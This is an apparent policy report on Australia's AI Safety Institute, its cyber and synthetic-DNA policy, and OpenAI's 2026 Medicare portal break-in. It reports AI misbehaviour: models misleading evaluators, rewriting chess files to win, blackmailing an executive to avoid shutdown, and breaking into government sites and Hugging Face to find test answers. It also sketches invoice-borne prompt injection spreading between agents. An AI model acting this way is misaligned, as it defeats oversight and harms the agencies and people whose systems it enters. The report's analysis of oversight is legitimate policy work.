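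In December 2025, about ten days after Australia announced its Institute, the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became coordinator of the network, which the United States had been the first to chair.

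The network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance on best practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, testers who work outside the developer. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened during testing. Members plan to focus on AI agents next. If Australia requires independent evaluation of frontier models, the guidance could save it from writing its own methods from scratch, but the network cannot make developers hand over their models.

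### Australia's part in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. More than 100 independent experts contributed, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries advised them. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can support it without agreeing to act on it.

Australia had a representative on the panel for each edition:

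| Edition | Australian representative | Civil society and industry contributors |
|---|---|---|
| First report, January 2025 | Professor Bronwyn Fox | Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence |
| Two updates, October and November 2025 | Liming Zhu, research director at CSIRO's Data61 | The same three groups and Good Ancestors |
| Second report, 2026 | Liming Zhu | The same four groups |

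The government's temporary AI expert group also contributed to the first edition, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for frontier regulation, later helped with evidence that campaigners use, though one contributor among so many is unlikely to have had much control over the conclusions.

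Some of those conclusions were awkward for a government that relied on existing law and voluntary cooperation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) notes research in which AI systems may have recognised that they were being tested and tried to mislead the evaluators. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The November update found that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained vulnerable to sophisticated attacks. It came out on 25 November, the day ministers announced the Institute and a week before the National AI Plan.

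### The memorandum with the United Kingdom

Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries intend to share information on emerging capabilities, risks and testing practices, conduct joint research on measuring and managing risks, and support the international network.

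*Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, by Charlton and Ayres, presents the agreement as a way to identify risks early. The UK Government's more specific account, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, says the two institutes will track how people could use frontier AI in cyber attacks and how it could strengthen defences. It also mentions possible staff exchanges.

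Australia mainly gains a direct connection to a more experienced institute. A new team in Canberra could learn in a few months of exchanges what might otherwise take years. However, the published aims do not include giving Australia access to unreleased models or warning it about incidents. The Medicare portal incident happened 24 days after the signing, and those aims would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government about it.

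Australia had signed a similar memorandum with Canada, published in March 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) creates no legally binding obligations, provides no money and does not authorise the sharing of classified information. It does require a joint workplan within 180 days, which is more concrete than anything in the overview of the British agreement. Canada and Australia singled out synthetic content, while the British government stressed cyber attacks.

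### Undertakings checked against action

The table lists Australia's undertakings on frontier AI that are specific enough to check. It omits the Paris and New Delhi summits because Australia made no such undertakings there.

| Undertaking | When Australia made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support an international research network on frontier safety | November 2023 | Met in November 2024, when Australia became a founding member |
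| Develop public sector capability | November 2023 | Met in 2026, when the Institute began testing frontier models |
| Build risk-based policies for frontier risks | November 2023 | Not met by binding rules; the government dropped the guardrails, and the six duties need legislation |
| Establish frameworks for frontier models available in Australia | May 2024 | Not yet met, for the same reason |
| Work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | May 2024 | Apparently not met; the Paris statement contains no thresholds |
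| Share testing practices and help to write testing guidelines | May 2024 | Met through joint tests in 2025 and the network's guidance in 2026 |
| Create an AI safety institute, on the ministers' reading of Seoul | May 2024 | Met late; announced in November 2025 and operating by July 2026 |
| Share information and conduct joint research with the United Kingdom | May 2026 | Too early to judge |

The government took 18 months after Seoul to announce the Institute, and longer to get it working. Ayres expected it to be running "early in 2026", and his department planned to have in-house testing of frontier AI by 30 April. But in its overview of the British memorandum, which is dated 25 May, the department still described the Institute as "currently being established". By July, Charlton was describing it as "up and running" and already testing the most powerful models.

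Ayres explained the timing only by saying that work had gone on over "the last few months" to get the capability right. That accounts for part of 2025 but not for the year after Seoul. The May 2025 election and the change of industry minister may have added to the delay, but he did not mention either.

Australia's promises on rules have been outstanding for longer. The Bletchley wording is loose enough for the government to count its voluntary safety standard and the National AI Plan as risk-based policies, but neither requires frontier developers to do anything. Legislation is not due until early 2027, so Australia will have gone more than three years after Bletchley without binding safety rules for the models it described at the summit as potentially catastrophic.

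## What the Australian AI Safety Institute does

The Australian AI Safety Institute is a small testing and advisory unit in the industry department. It began testing frontier models in mid-2026, but the government has not named the models or described any results. The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

### Its position, staff and budget

The Australian AI Safety Institute, which opened in mid-2026, has no Act of its own and can only advise the regulators that enforce the law. *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (Pollock, 2025) reported that when ministers announced the Institute, Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed a body that could hold developers accountable. The Institute has much less authority than that.

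In May 2026, the government appointed Kate Conroy to run the Institute, according to the Shepparton News. Conroy is a philosopher who had worked on AI risk policy for the Queensland government. She kept her job leading responsible AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. In a journalist's newsletter, *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, CW called her very qualified but thought that choosing her over someone from industry or with "real technical expertise" signalled what the government wanted.

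The people under her probably matter more for testing. In *AI Safety Forum*, his July speech in Sydney, Charlton said the team included experts who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, but he gave no headcount. Paul Salmon, a human factors professor who had supported the 2025 open letter asking for an institute, was due to start in July as its safety science research lead.

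The institute's team is probably small, judging by its budget. The department lists A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. AAP reported that the first year's share was A$3.5 million, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three. If each specialist costs A$250,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for about 35 people, with nothing left for computing.

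Some of the early money went on basic set-up. In planning papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, officials listed a project board, performance indicators, computer systems and hiring technical staff as steps towards a testing capability. The department redacted parts of the papers.

### How the Institute gets access to a model

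The Institute can test some models without the developer's help, either by paying for a chatbot that is already on sale or by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. It needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and usually also to test a version of a model without its normal safeguards. Testing that version shows what people could do with the model if they got around the safeguards.

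The government has sought that cooperation through memoranda of understanding. Industry minister Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed one on 1 April 2026. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), the two sides agree to "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the Institute, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The memorandum is a statement of intent with no legal effect, and it contains nothing about testing models, access before release or reporting incidents.

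In its own announcement, Anthropic described the agreement more generously. It promised to share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It also compared the agreement with its arrangements in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where it said early access had helped governments form an independent view of frontier AI. Anthropic may well give the Institute early access too, but it could stop keeping the promises in its announcement without breaching anything it had signed.

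Microsoft signed a similar memorandum on 23 April, the second such arrangement under the National AI Plan according to GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026). Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company will discuss "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities" with the Institute, which is more specific than anything in Anthropic's agreement. The Microsoft memorandum also has no legal effect and gives no right to see unreleased models.

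OpenAI, whose prototype entered the Medicare portal, apparently has no published memorandum with the federal government. The memorandum it signed in August 2026 is with the state of South Australia (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*). After the Medicare portal incident became public, OpenAI promised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to "AI cyber behaviour". This could eventually give the Institute earlier warnings, but the promise is to develop an approach and does not oblige OpenAI to report.

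Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time, and another government can interfere with it. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute usually tests such models before their public release. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House asked both companies to withhold these models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the administration was also choosing which organisations got early access to some models, although the White House described participation as voluntary.

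The British had a closer relationship with both companies than Australia has. If the United States applies the same policy to Australia, the Institute will receive new models late even when their developers want to share them. An Australian law could require access before a model goes on sale in Australia, but it might not help if the American government had told the developer to withhold the model.

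### The tests Charlton described in July 2026

Charlton told the forum that the Institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". He illustrated the danger with three experiments, none of which the Institute ran. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a model with points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets without finishing the race. In 2025, researchers asked advanced models to beat a powerful chess engine, and one that was losing altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces. Also in 2025, a developer gave a model control of a fictional company's email, and in 96% of trials the model tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down.

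These are good examples of misaligned behaviour, and Charlton made clear that the blackmail test was a deliberately engineered simulation. He wanted governments to get ahead of such behaviour "while it's still confined to the testing lab". It had already occurred outside the lab less than a month earlier, in the Medicare portal incident, which was not yet public.

He said much less about the Institute's own work, mentioning that it was testing frontier models with technical partners and had started in its first month of operations. Australia's AI Safety Institute names CSIRO and ASD among these partners. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025), updated in August 2026, adds that the tests take place "in secure environments" and inform the government about capabilities, risks and harms. In a secure environment, testers usually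 isolate the computers so that a model cannot reach outside systems.

The government has not said which models the Institute tested, whether it had access to them before release, which dangers it looked for, how it ran the tests or what it found. It also has not said whether any developer changed a model as a result. "Testing" could therefore mean work of very different cost and value, from running a standard set of questions through a commercial chatbot to spending weeks on skilled attempts to get help with a cyber attack.

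Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into hospital software could help criminals, and developers may share models only in confidence. But neither concern is a reason to withhold the kinds of test the Institute runs, or results for models that have been on sale for months. The UK AI Security Institute has published such results. According to the blog hey.paris, its December 2025 trends report drew on two years of evaluations and reported that success rates on cyber security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. These figures showed how quickly the danger was growing without revealing how to carry out an attack.

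### What happens to a finding

The National AI Plan directs the Institute's findings to ministers, agencies and regulators. Suppose its staff find that a chatbot on sale in Australia can locate unknown flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them. The finding could prompt action by several organisations:

| Organisation | What it could do |
|---|---|
| The developer | Strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model, if it agrees that there is a problem |
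| ASD | Tell hospitals how to protect their systems |
| Department of Home Affairs | Restrict federal agencies' use of the chatbot through its protective security rules |
| An existing regulator | Act if the company has broken a law that the regulator enforces, such as privacy law |
| National AI Centre | Turn the finding into practical guidance for businesses |
| The industry minister | Press the developer to act, or propose a new law |

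ASD's advice would probably be most useful in the first few days, because hospitals could start reducing the danger without the company's consent.

The finding might not reach everyone who could use it, because a developer that provides an unreleased model may want to limit whom the Institute tells. Neither the Anthropic nor the Microsoft memorandum covers this. If staff discovered the hospital problem before release, they might have to choose between warning hospitals promptly and keeping the developer's trust. Before testing begins, the government should agree with each developer on whom the Institute can tell.

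### Research on interacting agents and alignment

The Institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, on the risks that arise when AI agents interact. Charlton described an imagined city where every business has digital assistants that negotiate contracts and manage deliveries. Even if each assistant followed its instructions, together they could produce a bad result, just as careful drivers can still cause a traffic jam.

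The project also covers security. For example, a criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice, which a wholesaler's agent reads and passes to the agents of 50 shops. Each shop's agent trusts the wholesaler's, so the instruction spreads even though the criminal attacked only one company. Tests of a single model would probably miss this, and no business would see the whole chain. A regulator would also find it hard to act, because the criminal may be the only one who has done anything wrong.

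In July, the two institutes were still developing a framework to help researchers, policymakers and practitioners understand such risks. Charlton presented it as a foundation for future testing. The framework will be easier to judge once they publish it, because a method for finding the ways agents can fail is much more useful than a list of them.

The other project is on alignment, which Charlton described as making sure AI systems do what people intend. CSIRO leads it, with support from the Institute and British partners. The researchers are studying how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. A person can check one page of a model's work, but not the thousands of pages or lines of code that an agent might produce in a day, some of it too specialised for the person to judge. If the overseer approves bad work because it looks good, the model may learn to produce work that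 only looks good. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

This project bears more directly on loss of control than any other work the government has described at the Institute. The largest AI developers have worked on the same problem for years with far more money, so a small Australian team is unlikely to solve it alone. More realistically, the project would give Australia a few people who can tell whether a developer's claims about oversight are sound.

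Charlton compared alignment with aviation, where no aircraft flies without certification, and said Australia should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure. An aviation regulator can ground a plane, but the Institute has no power to grant or refuse certification for AI systems. Researchers also do not yet have a test reliable enough to base certification on.

### Money, priorities and independence

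Senator David Pocock compared the Institute's budget unfavourably with British and Canadian spending at a June hearing. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years and that Singapore spends about A$11 million a year. Australia's average is about A$7.5 million a year, so the gap with Canada is modest. Weatherall also cites the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, but that is a poor guide to what the Institute needs because testing a model costs far less than building one.

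The United Kingdom is well ahead on both funding and access. Its AI Security Institute has about A$120 million a year, AAP reported, or roughly 16 times Australia's annual average. Britain has only about two and a half times Australia's population, so its funding per person is about six times as high. The UK institute also has years of experience and has typically tested leading models before release, whereas Australia has published no example of doing so. But the UK institute's access is also voluntary. The UK government's memorandum with OpenAI is not legally binding, and the events of September showed that larger budgets and better relationships do not guarantee access.

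In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney proposed spending up to A$100 million a year on the Institute. The article calls this a modest increase. It is a tiny share of the federal budget but about 13 times the Institute's current funding, and a new organisation would struggle to hire that many specialists quickly. More money would pay for staff and computing, but it wouldn't give the Institute a right to see unreleased models. A stronger case for a large increase would explain which tests the Institute can't afford today, but the government publishes little about the tests it runs, which makes this difficult.

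A small budget also makes the choice of subjects more important. When ministers announced the Institute, Australians for AI Safety, the campaign group behind the open letters, called it a "great start" in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), but warned that its success depended on leadership and a focused mission. The mission is now very broad. Conroy told the July forum that she planned to cover immediate harms, especially to marginalised people, as well as frontier risks. The Institute also monitors AI's effects on families, communities and businesses, and Microsoft's memorandum includes joint work on emotional dependence on companion chatbots.

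This breadth is reasonable, since everyday harms are already affecting people and existing regulators can act on the Institute's advice. But those regulators can also hire their own experts or pay universities to help, while nobody else in the civilian government is responsible for testing what frontier models can do. If the Institute neglects that testing, it may not happen. With perhaps a few dozen staff, the Institute would probably do more good by reserving part of its budget for frontier testing and using the rest to help regulators.

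The Institute sits inside the industry department, which also wants AI companies to invest in Australia. Ayres' memorandum with Anthropic covers data centres, energy and start-ups alongside safety. Officials who want a company to build a data centre may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing test of its model. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but no Act protects the Institute if it does. A future minister could also redirect the Institute without asking Parliament. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus from testing models before release to commercial aims, according to the website Failure First.

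### The case for an adviser without powers

The government could create the Institute without legislation, so testing could start in 2026. Developers may also speak more openly to specialists who cannot penalise them. An engineer might mention a strange result from a training run to the Institute, but would probably ask a lawyer before telling a regulator. Charlton also argued that existing regulators can apply rules faster than a new one could, which makes shared technical advice more useful to them than a competing regulator.

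That argument does not apply to dangerous frontier models, which no existing regulator covers. Voluntary testing also reaches the most cooperative companies first, and their models may not be the ones that most need testing. Minderoo's *AI Roundtable Outcome Report* records that participants wanted the Institute to have "enforcement capability" as well as more resources.

Giving the Institute enforcement powers would risk losing some of the candour that makes an adviser useful. It would be better to give those powers to a separate body that can require outside testing, and have the Institute help it interpret the results. The government moved in this direction in November 2026. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that it proposed a new AI regulator and third-party evaluation of frontier models.

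## Advice and rules against cyber and biological misuse

Australia had no AI law covering the misuse of frontier models in 2026, so the agencies that already dealt with hacking and disease handled it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published advice two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. On biological weapons, officials mostly held internal discussions, and Australia apparently still does not require anyone to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The government placed no duties in either field on the companies that build the models.

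### The Directorate's first two notices

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and shared it with selected organisations for defensive work. The company reported that the model had found flaws that had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. On 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued a notice to government and businesses of every size. ASD explained that such models find existing flaws more cheaply rather than creating new ones, and that finding them used to take rare expertise and a lot of time.

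Most of the advice was familiar. ASD referred readers to its Information Security Manual and to the Essential Eight, a short list of baseline protections first published in 2017. It stressed speed more than usual, asking organisations to adopt a "patch every day mentality" (a patch is a software update that repairs a flaw). It also advised them to consider patching minor flaws, because an attacker can combine several of them into a serious attack. It further recommended taking systems off the internet where possible and replacing software that its maker no longer supports.

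ASD said organisations "should" do these things or were "encouraged" to do them, and attached no penalty. A dental practice with no technical staff is unlikely to start patching every day because of a notice. ASD's best suggestion for such a business was to consider cloud services, where the provider installs the patches.

By 30 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had evidence from a source outside Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had found that Mythos was the first model to link hacking tasks into a complete intrusion without human help, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at single tasks. On some runs it finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The simulated company had no alarms and no security staff defending it. The model often got stuck where the testers had divided the network into separate parts, especially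 between office computers and industrial equipment.

ASD concluded that existing defences still work if organisations apply them properly. That conclusion was fair in April, but it is less reassuring about later models. The British testers had also found that Mythos kept improving as they gave it more computing power, without reaching a limit.

The update also reported that Mythos had helped defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find 271 flaws that it fixed in a single release. But researchers had reproduced many of the model's techniques for finding flaws with cheap open-weight models, so ASD warned organisations not to assume that attackers would be many months behind the frontier. This limits what a law on frontier developers could achieve, since restricting the newest model helps only until a freely available model matches it.

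ASD apparently wrote its first advice without using Claude Mythos. Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms* reported that the agency did not directly answer whether it had sought access. Anthropic provided access in June, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Until then, Australian officials relied on Anthropic's account and on British tests.

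### Why a few hours matter

Suppose a software company releases a patch for a hospital's internet-facing server at 9 am on a Monday. The release also alerts attackers to the flaw. If they need ten days to turn it into a working attack, a hospital that patches every Sunday morning will have installed the fix four days before the attack is ready. If they need only six hours, the same hospital is exposed from Monday afternoon until Sunday morning, or nearly six days. Patching nightly at midnight would cut that to nine hours.

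Even then, nine hours may be enough for an attack, and no patch exists for a flaw that the attacker finds first. Organisations also need to limit what an intruder can reach. If the hospital separates its website from its patient records, someone who breaks into the website still has to get through another barrier to reach the records.

Faster patching has a cost, because a bad patch can take a service offline. Microsoft's June 2026 release alone contained 206 patches. An organisation that needed all of them and spent half an hour testing each would need more than 100 hours. In guidance for executives, boards and technical teams, the Australian Signals Directorate treated this as a decision for senior management and set out steps over four periods:

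- Immediately: name an executive who is accountable for AI risks, accept more brief outages from rapid patching, and check every day which services are exposed to the internet.
- In the short term: separate those services from each other and from the main network, and practise restoring from backups.
- In the medium term: prefer suppliers that deliver patches promptly, and consider using AI under human supervision to find flaws.
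- In the long term: rebuild systems so that no user or device is trusted automatically.

The request to accept outages is probably the most useful item, because technical staff often delay a patch when they expect to be blamed for a failure. But ASD left each board to decide how much disruption to tolerate.

In July, ASD told critical infrastructure operators to be ready to isolate important systems for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. A water utility might believe that its pumps are separate from its office network when both rely on the same login system or time signal. If the utility cut the connection in an emergency, the pumps could fail along with the office computers. Operators have to find and replace such shared systems well before an attack, which is a much bigger job than installing patches.

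### Which advice was binding

The Department of Home Affairs wrote separately to federal agencies, which must follow its Protective Security Policy Framework. In the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), the department warned that frontier AI, combined with known flaws and old systems, was creating a "vulnerability storm". According to Digital Watch, it told agencies to check their compliance with existing rules, confirm which executive was accountable, and close gaps that attackers with AI could exploit. The department also said agencies did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves. In June, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre adapted the advisory for its own country's agencies in *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026).

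It is unclear how far the advisory binds anyone. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* called it mandatory, but in the Australian Government's *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* (2025), Home Affairs describes its advisories as "guidance products" that help agencies apply the framework. The department's description is probably more accurate. When the government wants to compel a particular action, it can issue a direction instead. The Australian Government's *Direction 001-2026 on Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026), for example, required agencies to list certain networking systems, update them and report possible break-ins.

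The advisory therefore seems to have added urgency to existing duties without creating new ones. The framework requires Maturity Level Two of the Essential Eight for measures such as patching, but only 22% of government entities reached that level in 2025, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Progress ongoing to improve the Australian Government's cyber resilience*. Telling agencies to follow the existing rules could help if someone checked the results.

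Financial regulators also wrote to the companies they supervise. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission found that preparedness varied widely and urged faster action in a letter published in May, according to Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos* (2026). Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reported that the prudential regulator, APRA, named frontier models as a threat but proposed no new standards. A bank has more reason to act on these letters than on a notice from ASD, because the regulators can enforce rules that already apply to it.

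### What security advice leaves out

None of this advice changed the models, and an extortion gang could target a company that had not patched. ASD had no say in whether Anthropic built Mythos or who received it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) relied on developers' cooperation. In a mid-2026 update on "harnesses", software that coordinates several AI models and checks their work, ASD (2026) thanked Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for their help. It concluded that a good harness can make mid-range models perform about as well as the best ones. This helps both defenders and attackers who cannot get the newest models, which is another reason to doubt that controls on a few top models would be enough.

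The limits of this approach were clearest in July, after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of models, including an unreleased prototype, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was hosting and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models, to look for the answers to the test.

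In its notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations that adopt AI agents to restrict the agents' permissions, monitor their actions and require human approval for important ones. This is sensible advice for companies that use agents, but the failure happened inside OpenAI's own testing environment, where no Australian customer could have restricted anything. The same was true of the Medicare portal incident, which had happened in June but was not yet public. The July case also weakens ASD's April lesson about dividing networks, because software barriers can have flaws of their own.

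### Australian rules on synthetic DNA

Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and improve crops. The main safeguard against misuse when someone orders it is screening. The seller compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and, if it finds a match, checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

Australia regulates the import of synthetic DNA but not its screening. Under the Biosecurity Act 2015, importers need a permit for synthetic DNA that matches sequences from microorganisms or infectious agents, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid*. Officials consider what the DNA codes for and how the laboratory will use it, and can require work in a secure facility. Synthetic DNA that matches sequences from plants or animals is mostly exempt. The department regulates synthetic and natural sequences the same way because it considers their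 biosecurity risk to be the same.

These rules are good at preventing a careless laboratory from releasing a foreign disease. They are less suited to preventing deliberate misuse, because they depend on importers applying for permits and describing the material honestly. Separate laws cover genetically modified organisms, highly dangerous biological agents, and exports of sensitive technology. The Gene Technology Act 2000 regulates what people do with modified organisms, rather than particular materials or buyers.

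On 4 May 2026, more than 125 AI experts, biosecurity experts and members of the public asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to close the gap. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released their open letter under freedom of information law. The signatories pointed out that import permits do not require the buyer to use a seller that screens, and they made three requests:

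- Permits should allow purchases only from sellers that screen their orders.
- Officials should give priority to background checks on people who apply to import higher-risk material.
- The department should review the wider system, including DNA made in Australia and machines that make it on a laboratory bench.

The first request resembles what Good Ancestors proposed to the Senate in 2024. According to the letter, the Director of Biosecurity could impose the condition immediately, without new legislation. Leading suppliers already screen voluntarily, so most researchers would notice little change.

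A permit condition binds only people who apply for permits. A person planning an attack might ignore the permit system, and the condition would then work only if border officers found the parcel. The condition would still put commercial pressure on overseas sellers that Australia cannot regulate directly, because a company that refused to screen would lose its lawful Australian customers. Collins has apparently not published a reply.

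### What the government has said about AI and biological weapons

The government has said little in public. The National AI Plan and the government's response to the Senate committee, dated March 2026 and tabled on 1 April, both mention a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI, but neither announces a duty to screen. The idea had already reached ministers' offices before the plan came out. Emails in the same release show that a ministerial adviser raised synthetic DNA with the department on 20 November 2025, twelve days before the plan's publication.

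The Department of Home Affairs has released heavily redacted records of interagency meetings. In one, officials thought that current rules offered "a certain level of protection for now" but might need adjusting. In another, dated 30 January 2026, the agriculture department noted that traditional DNA companies had a good record of screening their own orders, but that falling costs were bringing new companies into the market. Home Affairs reported that the United States was encouraging friendly countries to consider screening frameworks. Officials also stressed that they did not want to burden a valuable industry.

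They therefore knew that voluntary screening might become less reliable, and chose to keep monitoring it. The redactions may hide stronger measures. There are good reasons not to publish an assessment of how someone might make a weapon, but they don't apply to a screening requirement, which works only if sellers and buyers know about it.

Chemical weapons have received even less attention in the government's public statements on AI, although Australia has a strong record in this area. It convened the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls, after Iraq used chemical weapons in 1984. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) noted that the group had discussed AI, and urged the government to review its own controls on DNA synthesis and new chemical compounds.

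### Screening rules in other countries

The United States has gone further than Australia. On 5 November 2026, the White House released a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, which must check customers and sequences. These duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The British government was considering legislation in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). New Zealand and the European Union also have proposals.

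Australia may benefit from these rules without doing anything. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers could adopt screening worldwide to keep their access to American buyers. If so, an Australian university's orders from a large supplier would be screened too. A buyer with bad intentions would look for a supplier that had not adopted screening, and an Australian condition would target those suppliers.

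People disagree about how much AI adds to the danger. The open letter cites a study in which a model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. The Congressional Research Service points out that someone still has to make and test whatever an AI system designs, and that the design may not work. It also reports a concern that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools would miss. Screening is worth having under either view because it is cheap, but the lists and tools would need regular updates.

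### Why the cyber response was faster

Mythos gave officials a date, a named model and results that outsiders could check. ASD already had a website, a large audience and a set of recommendations that it could reissue within days. It needed no new powers, and the organisations that took the advice paid to carry it out. The advice was worth following even if the warnings about AI were exaggerated, because unpatched software had been a problem for decades.

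No similar public event forced a decision on biological misuse. The evidence came mostly from tests of what models know, and the most useful measure was a rule rather than advice. Responsibility was also divided. The agriculture department controls import permits, Home Affairs coordinates the agencies, and the AI specialists work in the industry department. The National AI Plan leaves each regulator to handle AI risks in its own area, so a question about AI and weapons went to the minister for agriculture.

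Advice can do more to limit the harm from cyber attacks than from biological ones. A hospital can patch its servers before an attack and restore its records from backups afterwards. People cannot do much to prepare for an unknown virus, and a vaccine would take months even if everything went well. Prevention therefore has to happen earlier, when someone asks a model for help or orders the materials. In Australia, checks at both points still depend largely on the voluntary policies of private companies.

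## The Medicare portal incident and the rapid review

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was researching government spending on skin medicines. The website belongs to Services Australia, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The government believes the model saw no personal information. Officials learned of the break-in only in September, and apparently no Australian law required OpenAI to tell them. A rapid review by federal agencies produced 18 recommendations, which the government accepted on 10 November.

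### What the model did

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation of the incident. OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret published information by giving them research questions. In this case, the question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

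The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in Parliament, places this between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. The government gives the date as 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The model went past the portal's access limits, ran commands, read internal files and source code, and wrote files to a server. OpenAI says the model was still looking for the spending figures.

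OpenAI later found activity on four Australian websites:

- Services Australia: the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient or client records.
- Australian Institute of Health and Welfare: agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed.
- Victorian Department of Health: agents obtained reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to make accessible.
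- NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research: a model using a public crime-mapping tool received system settings and logs, but no individual crime records.

Albanese said the direct implications of the Medicare portal incident were minor, though a similar event elsewhere might be more serious. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way when he announced the government's response in November.

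OpenAI's account of the harm has changed in one respect. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Credentials can let an intruder return, although OpenAI also said it had found no sign of ongoing access.

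### How the news reached ministers

After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour and discovered the Medicare portal break-in. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

| Stage | Dates (eastern Australia) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
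| OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to Services Australia noticing it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
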